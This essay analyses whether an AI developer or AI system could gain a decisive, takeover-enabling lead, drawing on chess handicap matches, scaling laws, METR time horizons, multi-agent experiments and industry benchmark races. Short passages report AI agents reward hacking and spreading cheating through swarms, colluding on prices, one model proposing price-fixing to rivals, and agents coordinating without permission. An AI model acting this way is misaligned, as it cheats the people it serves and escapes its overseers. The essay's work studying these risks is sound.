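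In 2021, the AI researcher Andy Jones measured the effect of training in Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw. A program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. The result depended on the ratio of the two programs' computing power, so neither gained if both doubled it. This moderate edge becomes much larger over a long match, because a player who wins two-thirds of single games has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 101 games.

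Chess matches in which a program starts at a disadvantage measure how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. In 2007 the program Rybka played every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won 5½ to 2½. In 2016 the program Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½ to 1½ despite giving him extra material or moves. But when Komodo played without one of its knights in 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5 to 1.

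Players usually value a knight at 3 points, about 8 per cent of the 39 points each side starts with. Komodo's rating was roughly 900 points higher than Smerdon's, though programs and people have separate rating lists. A rating gap that large predicts a score of over 99 per cent for the stronger player when both sides start with equal pieces. Komodo's much greater skill was therefore worth less than a knight.

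A chess program's results also depend on how it uses its skill. Most programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor way to recover from a bad position against someone who makes mistakes. Developers later trained versions of the program Leela Chess Zero to play with missing pieces. These versions keep the position complicated and have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight.

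A new AI with no factories or soldiers would be at a much greater disadvantage than a chess player missing a knight. But unlike the chess player, it might be able to improve its position before fighting. It could build up resources through trade, and it might recruit allies, as Cortés did when he won with the help of local people. Chess players also see the whole board, so the game leaves out surprise, which often helps the weaker side in war.

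### Slow gains and long tasks

AI models improve slowly by one common measure. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, and developers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a small power of the computing power C that developers use in training:

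loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Later versions of this scaling law include a minimum loss that no amount of computing power can remove, because even a perfect model could not always predict which word a writer would choose.

An 11 per cent reduction in loss may still be valuable. If the loss starts at 3, the reduction raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct word from about 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. These improvements multiply across words, so the model becomes about 26 times as likely to produce a ten-word passage correctly.

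The same multiplication applies to tasks with many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. That chance is 50% when n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Number of steps it has an even chance of completing | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
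| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

In each row, the system makes a tenth as many errors as in the row above and can complete tasks about ten times as long. But on a test made up only of 100-step tasks, the score hardly moves at first, then rises steeply, then levels off near 100 per cent. A test can therefore show diminishing returns just because it has a maximum score, as the SAT would have done for gifted 17-year-olds.

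The example assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. If it fixed nine out of ten, an accuracy of 99 per cent would be as good as 99.9 per cent. Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do partly because learning to check its work may greatly improve a model's results without much effect on its prediction of the next word.

### Forecasting a chaotic system

Greater accuracy helps much less in a chaotic system such as the weather, where small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy allows 3.3 more doublings (log₂10) before that point, so the forecast stays useful for 6.6 days longer. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would therefore add only 20 days, while a thousandfold reduction in errors would let the system in the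 table complete tasks about a thousand times as long.

In the real atmosphere, better data probably extends forecasts even less. Small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so each improvement in the data adds less time than the last. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks, however good the measurements. Amodei expected even an extremely powerful AI to predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than people and computers do today.

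To the extent that wars and politics are like the weather, a much more intelligent planner would not see much further ahead than its rivals. A superintelligence would then have less of an advantage than people often imagine in knowing how a complicated plan will turn out. But it might not need to know. An AI that reacted much faster than its opponents could gain a great deal by correcting for events as they happened, as a pilot does with gusts of wind. It could also choose plans that depended less on forecasts.

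### The length of tasks that AI completes

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their ability by how long people take to do the same tasks. It times skilled professionals on the tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time, called the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time.

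*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, gives new results that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An increase from 50 minutes to 40 hours is 48-fold, or 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at that pace. This matches the 20 months between the two METR reports.

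METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or AI copies could solve them at the same time. Running more copies therefore cannot easily substitute for a longer horizon. But the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people whose completion times were used to measure difficulty were also new to each project, and someone who knew it well would probably have been faster.

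METR's data also provide a check on the step-accuracy example. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR runs each task six times, and among tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If its failures had been random slips, it should have succeeded about half the time on every one of these tasks, and only about 3 per cent of them should have produced six successes or six failures. Many of its failures must therefore have come from something it could not do. Repeated attempts at these tasks would have raised its success rate to at most about two-thirds, and fewer slips would not have helped with the rest.

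The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. An AI can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time may conceal periods of faster and slower progress. The uneven scale also affects Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to research on AI capability, which relied on task lengths.

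The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when models reached a given horizon by about four months in either direction. Recent models' horizons are especially hard to measure because these models complete most of the older tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its calculations had reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

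Models are still weaker at work that requires judgement and that a computer cannot check automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but both are closer to choosing a strategy than to writing a program.

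### What a lead looks like in different units

The apparent size of a lead also depends on the unit used to measure it. At the current pace, a developer 3.6 months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks half as long as the leader's can. In the step-accuracy example, that model makes twice as many errors.

| Measure | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per step | 99.9% | 99.8% |
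| Steps it has an even chance of completing | 693 | 346 |
| Chance of completing 1,000 steps | 37% | 14% |
| Chance of completing 5,000 steps | 0.67% | 0.0045% |

The two models are almost equal on a test of single steps, but the leader is about 150 times as likely to succeed on a task of 5,000 steps. Even the leader would nearly always fail at the longer task. In the weather example, halving the errors would let the leader forecast two days further ahead.

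Returns to intelligence therefore depend on the task and the unit of measurement, so forecasters have no single curve to extrapolate. A takeover would probably involve long chains of technical work, where a small lead in accuracy can be decisive, and predictions about people and events, where even a large lead may add little. Nobody has measured how much a lead helps when a plan needs both.

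## Experiments with groups of AI agents

A developer with a small lead in ability could try to widen it by running thousands of copies of its model at once. How much this helps depends on how well the copies work together. Hadfield and Koh think copies might avoid many of the coordination costs that limit human organisations, as do Imas and colleagues. But in experiments since 2025, teams of AI agents have had many of the same problems as teams of people.

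### Work that divides and work that doesn't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents in an independent team worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an agent called the orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in a decentralised team debated as equals. A hybrid team had an orchestrator but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. The table compares the teams' average success rates with those of single agents.

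| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 81% higher | 57% higher |
| Web research | 32% | 9% higher | 35% lower |
| Office tasks | 63% | 6% higher | 11% lower |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 2% higher | 19% lower |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 2% lower | 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 39% lower | 70% lower |

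Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. Planning in Minecraft does not divide in this way. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent.

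Much of the loss came from a fixed limit on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Teams and single agents had the same number, averaging only 4,800 per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, or roughly 670 tokens a turn, while hybrid teams took 44 turns, which left about 110 for each. An organisation with more money would not have to ration its agents so tightly, so the experiment shows that coordination uses many tokens but not how well a team with a higher limit would do.

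Imas and colleagues quote the paper's finding that independent teams amplified errors up to 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not of how many more wrong answers they gave. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. When an orchestrator checked the work, the amplification fell to 4.4 times and teams failed about as often as single agents.

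The paper's best-supported result is that teams add little once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Better models will exceed that rate on more tasks, but they will also make harder tasks worth attempting. Teams may therefore stay useful on the hardest tasks AI can do, which are also the tasks on which two leading projects would compete.

Kim and colleagues also varied team size, up to nine agents, using two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents when they debated as equals. This fits the claim by Imas and colleagues that greater competence need not lead to larger organisations, but two models are very weak evidence.

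### Why teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular systems for running teams of agents, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. The teams failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, depending on the system. After closely studying 150 records of teams at work, the researchers identified 14 types of failure, which they grouped by source: the design of the system, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. Their published data cover more than 1,600 records.

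These failure rates are often used to measure how badly agents coordinate, but they count every kind of failure, including ones a single agent can make, such as ignoring its instructions or forgetting to check its work. The systems also worked on different tasks, so a rate of 87 per cent may partly reflect a harder test. To isolate how much coordination lowers performance, researchers have to give the same task to a single agent, as Kim and colleagues did.

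Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three models doing diagnostic investigations, and Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures than the other two. Agents rarely withheld relevant information (0.8 per cent) or ignored what another agent told them (1.9 per cent). They more often strayed from the task (7.4 per cent) or approved incorrect work (9.1 per cent). Checking failures were strongly associated with failure of the whole task. These are largely failures of competence, so competence and coordination may well improve together.

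Other problems come from the way a group reaches a decision. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), criticism from the other agents led a minority to drop a correct view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that such failures often mirror those of human teams and can be more common among AI agents.

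Conformity removes much of the benefit of having a group. If nine agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 73 per cent of the time. If eight of them copy the first to speak, the group is right only 60 per cent of the time and uses nine times the compute of a single agent. Copies of one model may lose this benefit even if they never talk to each other, because they share blind spots.

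### One agent thinking longer or many at once

Computing power can go to many agents at once or to one agent that thinks for longer. In April 2026, Tran and Kiela compared the two on questions that require combining several facts, with equal budgets of 100 to 10,000 tokens. According to the summary in *Stanford Refutes Multi-Agent AI*, single agents were more accurate in all three model families tested. Many earlier comparisons had favoured teams because the teams could use two to four times as many tokens.

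*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared teams with a single model that answered each question many times from scratch and then took the most common answer. With equal computing power, teams that debated scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the single model, and teams that combined several drafts scored 2.7 points higher. This is compatible with the previous result, because teams can be better than a simple vote and still worse than one long, connected line of thought.

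In *Swarm scaling*, a September 2026 post that Clark (2026) discusses in *Import AI 475*, Toby Ord estimated how much extra agents help. He found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. More generally, n agents performed about as well as one agent with n^λ times the tokens, and Imas and colleagues report that λ was between 0.48 and 0.68. The table extends this rule to larger swarms.

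| Number of agents | Possible speed-up | Tokens needed, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 5 times | 2 to 3 times as many |
| 100 | 9 to 23 times | 4 to 11 times as many |
| 10,000 | 83 to 525 times | 19 to 120 times as many |

The main benefit of a swarm is therefore speed. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that λ understates the economic value of AI teams, since finishing sooner is often worth a great deal. If the first project to reach a goal wins everything, a leader might pay 20 times as much to finish 500 times faster.

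The exponent λ plays the same role in the growth equation for AI research, where it accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, Ord's range gives returns to research between 0.96 and 1.36, which includes the threshold for accelerating growth. Ord had hoped for a lower λ. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes the result as evidence that swarms make an intelligence explosion more likely.

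The largest known test came in September 2026, when OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 13 million each. Each agent therefore used some 2,700 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues gave an entire team. In an interview published as *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), Patel said the total was equivalent to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said that running agents side by side is less efficient because no single agent has the full context. He added that there isn't yet good science on teams of this size.

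According to Imas and colleagues, Brown attributed less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and most of the rest to what a single agent can do over a long task. Brown is well informed and had no obvious reason to play down his own field. But he gave this estimate in conversation, and it is hard to divide credit between two things that a result needed. If Ord's rule held for 10,000 agents, one agent of the same ability would have needed between ten months and five years to do what the group did in four days, assuming it could keep track of the work for that long. Coordination may therefore have saved a lot of time even if it contributed few of the ideas.

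### Responsibility and bad habits

Three studies from November 2026 looked at both how agents behave in groups and how much they get done. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) asked why teams sometimes act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could deal with it. Agents in teams checked less, and when they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on.

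Adding communication through group chats or criticism from other agents had inconsistent effects on this problem. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, as did having the coordinator write down what safe work required. Human organisations use similar remedies, such as safety officers and written procedures. The problem therefore looks easier to fix than the limits on dividing up a task, though the remedies add some of the management work that copies were supposed to avoid.

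In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which people shared a resource. The group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. This supports Bostrom's argument that a world with a single top authority could avoid wasteful competition. To get that benefit, however, people would have to let whoever controlled the shared agent control their access to the resource. The simulations do not show that a shared agent would stay fair once it had that power.

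Sumer Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and six leading models. Of the agents that hardly ever cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Seeing the cheat rejected deterred few of them, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks.

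Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If each cheat had three honest neighbours and 44 per cent of them copied it, it would produce 1.3 new cheats on average, enough for cheating to keep spreading until no honest agents were left. This would be a serious problem for anyone who tried to run an empire with copies. Shulman suggested in 2008 that an owner could ensure loyalty by testing copies thoroughly, but Vaid's agents would have passed if they were tested one at a time.

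Poor teamwork among AI agents does not rule out dangerous coordination. METR found that many OpenAI agents had coordinated without permission in a July 2026 incident.

### Bargaining and collusion

Agents with different owners have to bargain, and the better model usually gets the better deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Some employees had the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold items for about $2.70 more and bought them for about $2.50 less, when the median price was $12. People with the weaker model did not seem to notice they were getting worse deals.

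*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models when AI buyers and sellers negotiated over consumer products. Some agents spent more than their budget or accepted unreasonable prices. A more capable agent can therefore take a larger share of the gains from trade, but in these experiments both sides could refuse a deal. The experiments measure the terms of trade between strong and weak agents, and provide little evidence about whether a strong agent would keep trading if it could take the goods.

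Speed can also be an advantage in such markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, AI customers tended to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did, so a slightly less capable agent that replied faster could have taken most of the sales.

AI agents acting as sellers have also colluded. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first posted in 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market with few sellers. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged. In early 2026, the testing company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation.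 Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to its rivals that they all charge the same prices, and the rivals raised theirs.

Price collusion shows that separate AI agents can find a common interest against their customers, as AIs would have to do against humans in a joint takeover. But a price agreement is much easier to keep than an agreement to divide the world, because each seller can see what the others charge and respond the next day.

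### Swarms as a route to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger versions of existing systems, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves AI, and several could happen together. The paper counts a system as superintelligent only if it is more capable than large organisations of people, so a group of agents that worked only as well as a good company would not qualify.

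Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more hardware, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run 10 billion agents for every one they can run today. By Ord's rule, that many agents working on a single problem would be worth between 63,000 and 6.3 million times as much as one. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that swarms will bring such dramatic gains. The exponent in Ord's rule was also measured on small teams, so it is a poor guide to billions of agents.

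Some of the limits seem likely to last because they come from the task rather than the agents. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 100 steps of an hour each, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 20 steps long. One agent would need 100 hours. Five agents might need little more than 20 hours, but even a million would need at least 20. More intelligent agents could find a plan with a shorter chain, but extra copies of the same agent could not finish the original plan in under 20 hours.

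AI research contains many such chains. Brown thinks mathematics suits AI unusually well because it depends almost entirely on thought, while machine learning needs experiments that often have to run one after another (许, in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese summary of the interview). He considered a threefold speedup in research already enormous and did not expect a hundredfold jump overnight. The fact that a swarm solved a famous mathematical problem in four days is therefore weak evidence that a swarm could design a much better AI in the same time.

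Other limits look more temporary. Kim and colleagues point out that agents have to put their reasoning into words before others can use it, which takes time and tokens. They suggest that future models might share their internal states directly. Training could also help, since developers have mostly trained models to work alone. But training agents to cooperate may not be easy. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers have found that agents trained together readily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the task.

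*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some recent models keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they ever did in training. Tillman expects better teamwork among agents to extend these gains. If so, experiments from 2025 will understate what a well-funded team can do, especially those that used a few thousand tokens. Imas and colleagues propose measuring this directly by adding identical copies of a model, each with the same computing power, and repeating the test with every new generation of models.

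Ord's exponent is well below the threshold for a single giant firm, but it describes agents working on the same problem. If an organisation gives separate problems to separate teams, its total output grows roughly in proportion to the number of teams. A leader with ten times as many agents as its rival would produce three to five times as much on one problem and about ten times as much across many unrelated ones. At the levels measured so far, coordination overhead reduces but doesn't remove the advantage of having more computers.

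## Evidence from the AI industry

Several companies now have both strong models and enough computers to run thousands of copies of them, so their record can show whether a lead in AI tends to grow or shrink. Their record is a partial test of theories about self-improvement, because people still direct most of the research.

### How long leads have lasted

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous best was 169, shared by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and an earlier Anthropic model. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI equaled about four months of progress. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and Epoch reported that the two models were roughly tied. OpenAI caught up so quickly because it was already well into building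 its next model when Fable 5.2 came out.

Earlier leads also closed faster than their size suggested. The table lists every time the top score in Epoch's data passed from one company to another between September 2024 and June 2026. The margin is the leader's advantage over the best model from any other company.

| Leader's last record | Margin | Margin in months of average progress | Time until a rival passed it |
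|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | 7.5 points | 6.4 | 104 days (Google) |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 2.0 points | 1.7 | 16 days (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 3.4 points | 2.9 | 42 days (Google) |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.8 points | 2.4 | 23 days (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 5.8 points | 5.0 | 47 days (Anthropic) |

Each lead closed in roughly a third to a half of the time that average progress would have taken. But the table starts each count at the leader's last record, so it leaves out the months when OpenAI kept beating its own best score. OpenAI held the top score for 596 of the 635 days in this period. A company can evidently stay in front for a long time without its lead growing, since OpenAI's margin was smaller in April 2026 than in December 2024.

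All these margins are rough. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which Epoch later raised to 169, a revision more than half the size of Anthropic's lead in November. Epoch's trend put the best score in mid-November at about 168, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174, and Fable 5.2 was at the very top of that range.

The companies were even closer in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with scores between 166 and 169. Google's previous release, one of its smaller models, had scored 157 in early September.

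An overall score can also hide differences in what models do well. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which covers commercially valuable fields such as chip design and finance, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly in software engineering. One company could therefore lead in some of the skills a takeover would require while a rival led in others. A record score also doesn't mean that a model can replace skilled staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

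### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models show roughly what AI capabilities a company or government could have without developing its own model, if it has the computers to run them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first matching an open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Other important open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release.

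Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study that went back to 2023. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at a rate of 14 points a year. The four-month figure is lower partly because Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months.

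These figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may tune them more heavily to the public tests. The lag also varies by field. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for a takeover than most other skills.

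The gap between open and closed models was once much larger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four tests suited to the models of each period and set the best result at 100. On this scale, the open model Llama 2 scored 40 in 2023, against 76 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94, against 96 for GPT-4o. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended one such trend line to a gap of zero on that date. Dborin also averaged 18 tests and found a steady lag of just under five months. The steady lag was the better guide, because on 3 December Raschka found the best open model still 93 days behind.

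Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a gap between the leader and its followers that resets with every round of releases. Followers reach the level the leader had a few months earlier, while the leader advances at about the same speed. This pattern gives little support to den Otter's picture of a machine without equals, but it does not show followers fully catching up either.

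### How knowledge reaches rivals

Rivals can learn from a model just by using it. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. This can save much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers, but it works only if the leading company lets others use its model.

AI companies also learn from each other's published research. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Keeping methods secret has not always held competitors back for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later and published its model's weights and a description of its method. DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI, among other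 things, that such a model was possible.

Employees who leave also take what they know with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and California generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025 with many former colleagues. By July 2026 the company had a model that scored 150 on Epoch's index, about what OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier. Thinking Machines also raised a lot of money, so its staff's experience was not the only reason for its progress.

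Some advantages are harder to copy. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), closed companies may be able to keep training their models on user feedback that developers of downloadable weights do not receive. The company with the most customers would then improve its models fastest and attract more customers. However, no company's lead has yet grown steadily in this way.

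All these routes take weeks or months. That has been fast enough to keep leads small at the present pace of progress, but might not be if progress became much faster.

### Models that the public cannot use

Public scores compare only released models, and companies do not always release their best ones. Suppose two companies appear tied, but one releases each model as soon as it is ready and the other tests for five months first. The second company is five months ahead, or about 6 points on Epoch's index. If both wait five months, the public comparison is accurate.

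Some evidence suggests that AI companies can hold leads that public scores don't show. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 in April 2026, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview does not appear in Epoch's table of general scores, which includes only models with enough public test results. Although OpenAI led that table by 5.8 points that month, Anthropic may already have been level or ahead. In November, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026).

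Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If closed companies typically hold models back for two months and open developers publish at once, the real lag of open models is two months longer than the gap between release dates. A hidden lead should also last longer than a public one, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot use. Meanwhile, the company that owns the hidden model can use it to build its next one.

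### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic tried to measure this feedback in a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, and people supervised all of it.

The estimate is useful mainly because the change is so large. Even if the ratings were twice as generous as they should be, Claude's share would still have grown more than tenfold in six months. The size of the share at any one time is less reliable. A model may give too much credit to work by a similar model, and nobody outside the company can check the records. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had a financial interest in showing rapid progress. A share of the work is also different from a share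 of the results, since a thousand routine experiments may matter less than one decision about which experiments to run.

If Claude instantly did the 26 per cent of the work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would raise this figure. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used.

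Figures for code are even higher. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported from a securities filing that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers produce 45 times as much code but research is less than twice as fast, either most of the extra code must be worth little or something else must be holding the research back. One obstacle is that people have to review the code, which The Decoder calls the company's new bottleneck.

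Choosing what to do next is among the research tasks people have kept for themselves, so skill at it may be a better sign of whether AI could take over research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The share of cases in which it matched the human researcher's judgement rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Difficult points are not typical of research, so these figures do not show how well Claude would run a whole project.

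If this feedback already favoured the leader, Anthropic should be pulling away, but OpenAI matched its November score within days. Anthropic's best score had risen from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a rate of almost 28 points a year and twice the earlier trend. Some of that rise is probably due to Epoch's revisions, which raised the scores of two other recent models by 2 or 3 points. Without a revision of that size, the rate would be about 22 points a year, still faster than the earlier trend. Since OpenAI drew level, it must have sped up too. This looks more like the industry-wide acceleration that Hanson predicted than like one project pulling ahead. The acceleration may also have little to do with AI research by AI, since both companies were buying far more computers over the same months.

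### Why high costs favour a few companies

A leading AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead while its existing products lose value. According to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. In less than 18 months, that cost fell 750-fold to 0.04 cents, much faster than the average.

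When the cost of a given level of ability falls 13-fold a year, it falls by more than half in four months. If a company releases the best model in January, by May anyone may be able to download a similarly capable one and run it for less than half the original cost. The company therefore has only a few months to charge much more than its rivals for that model.

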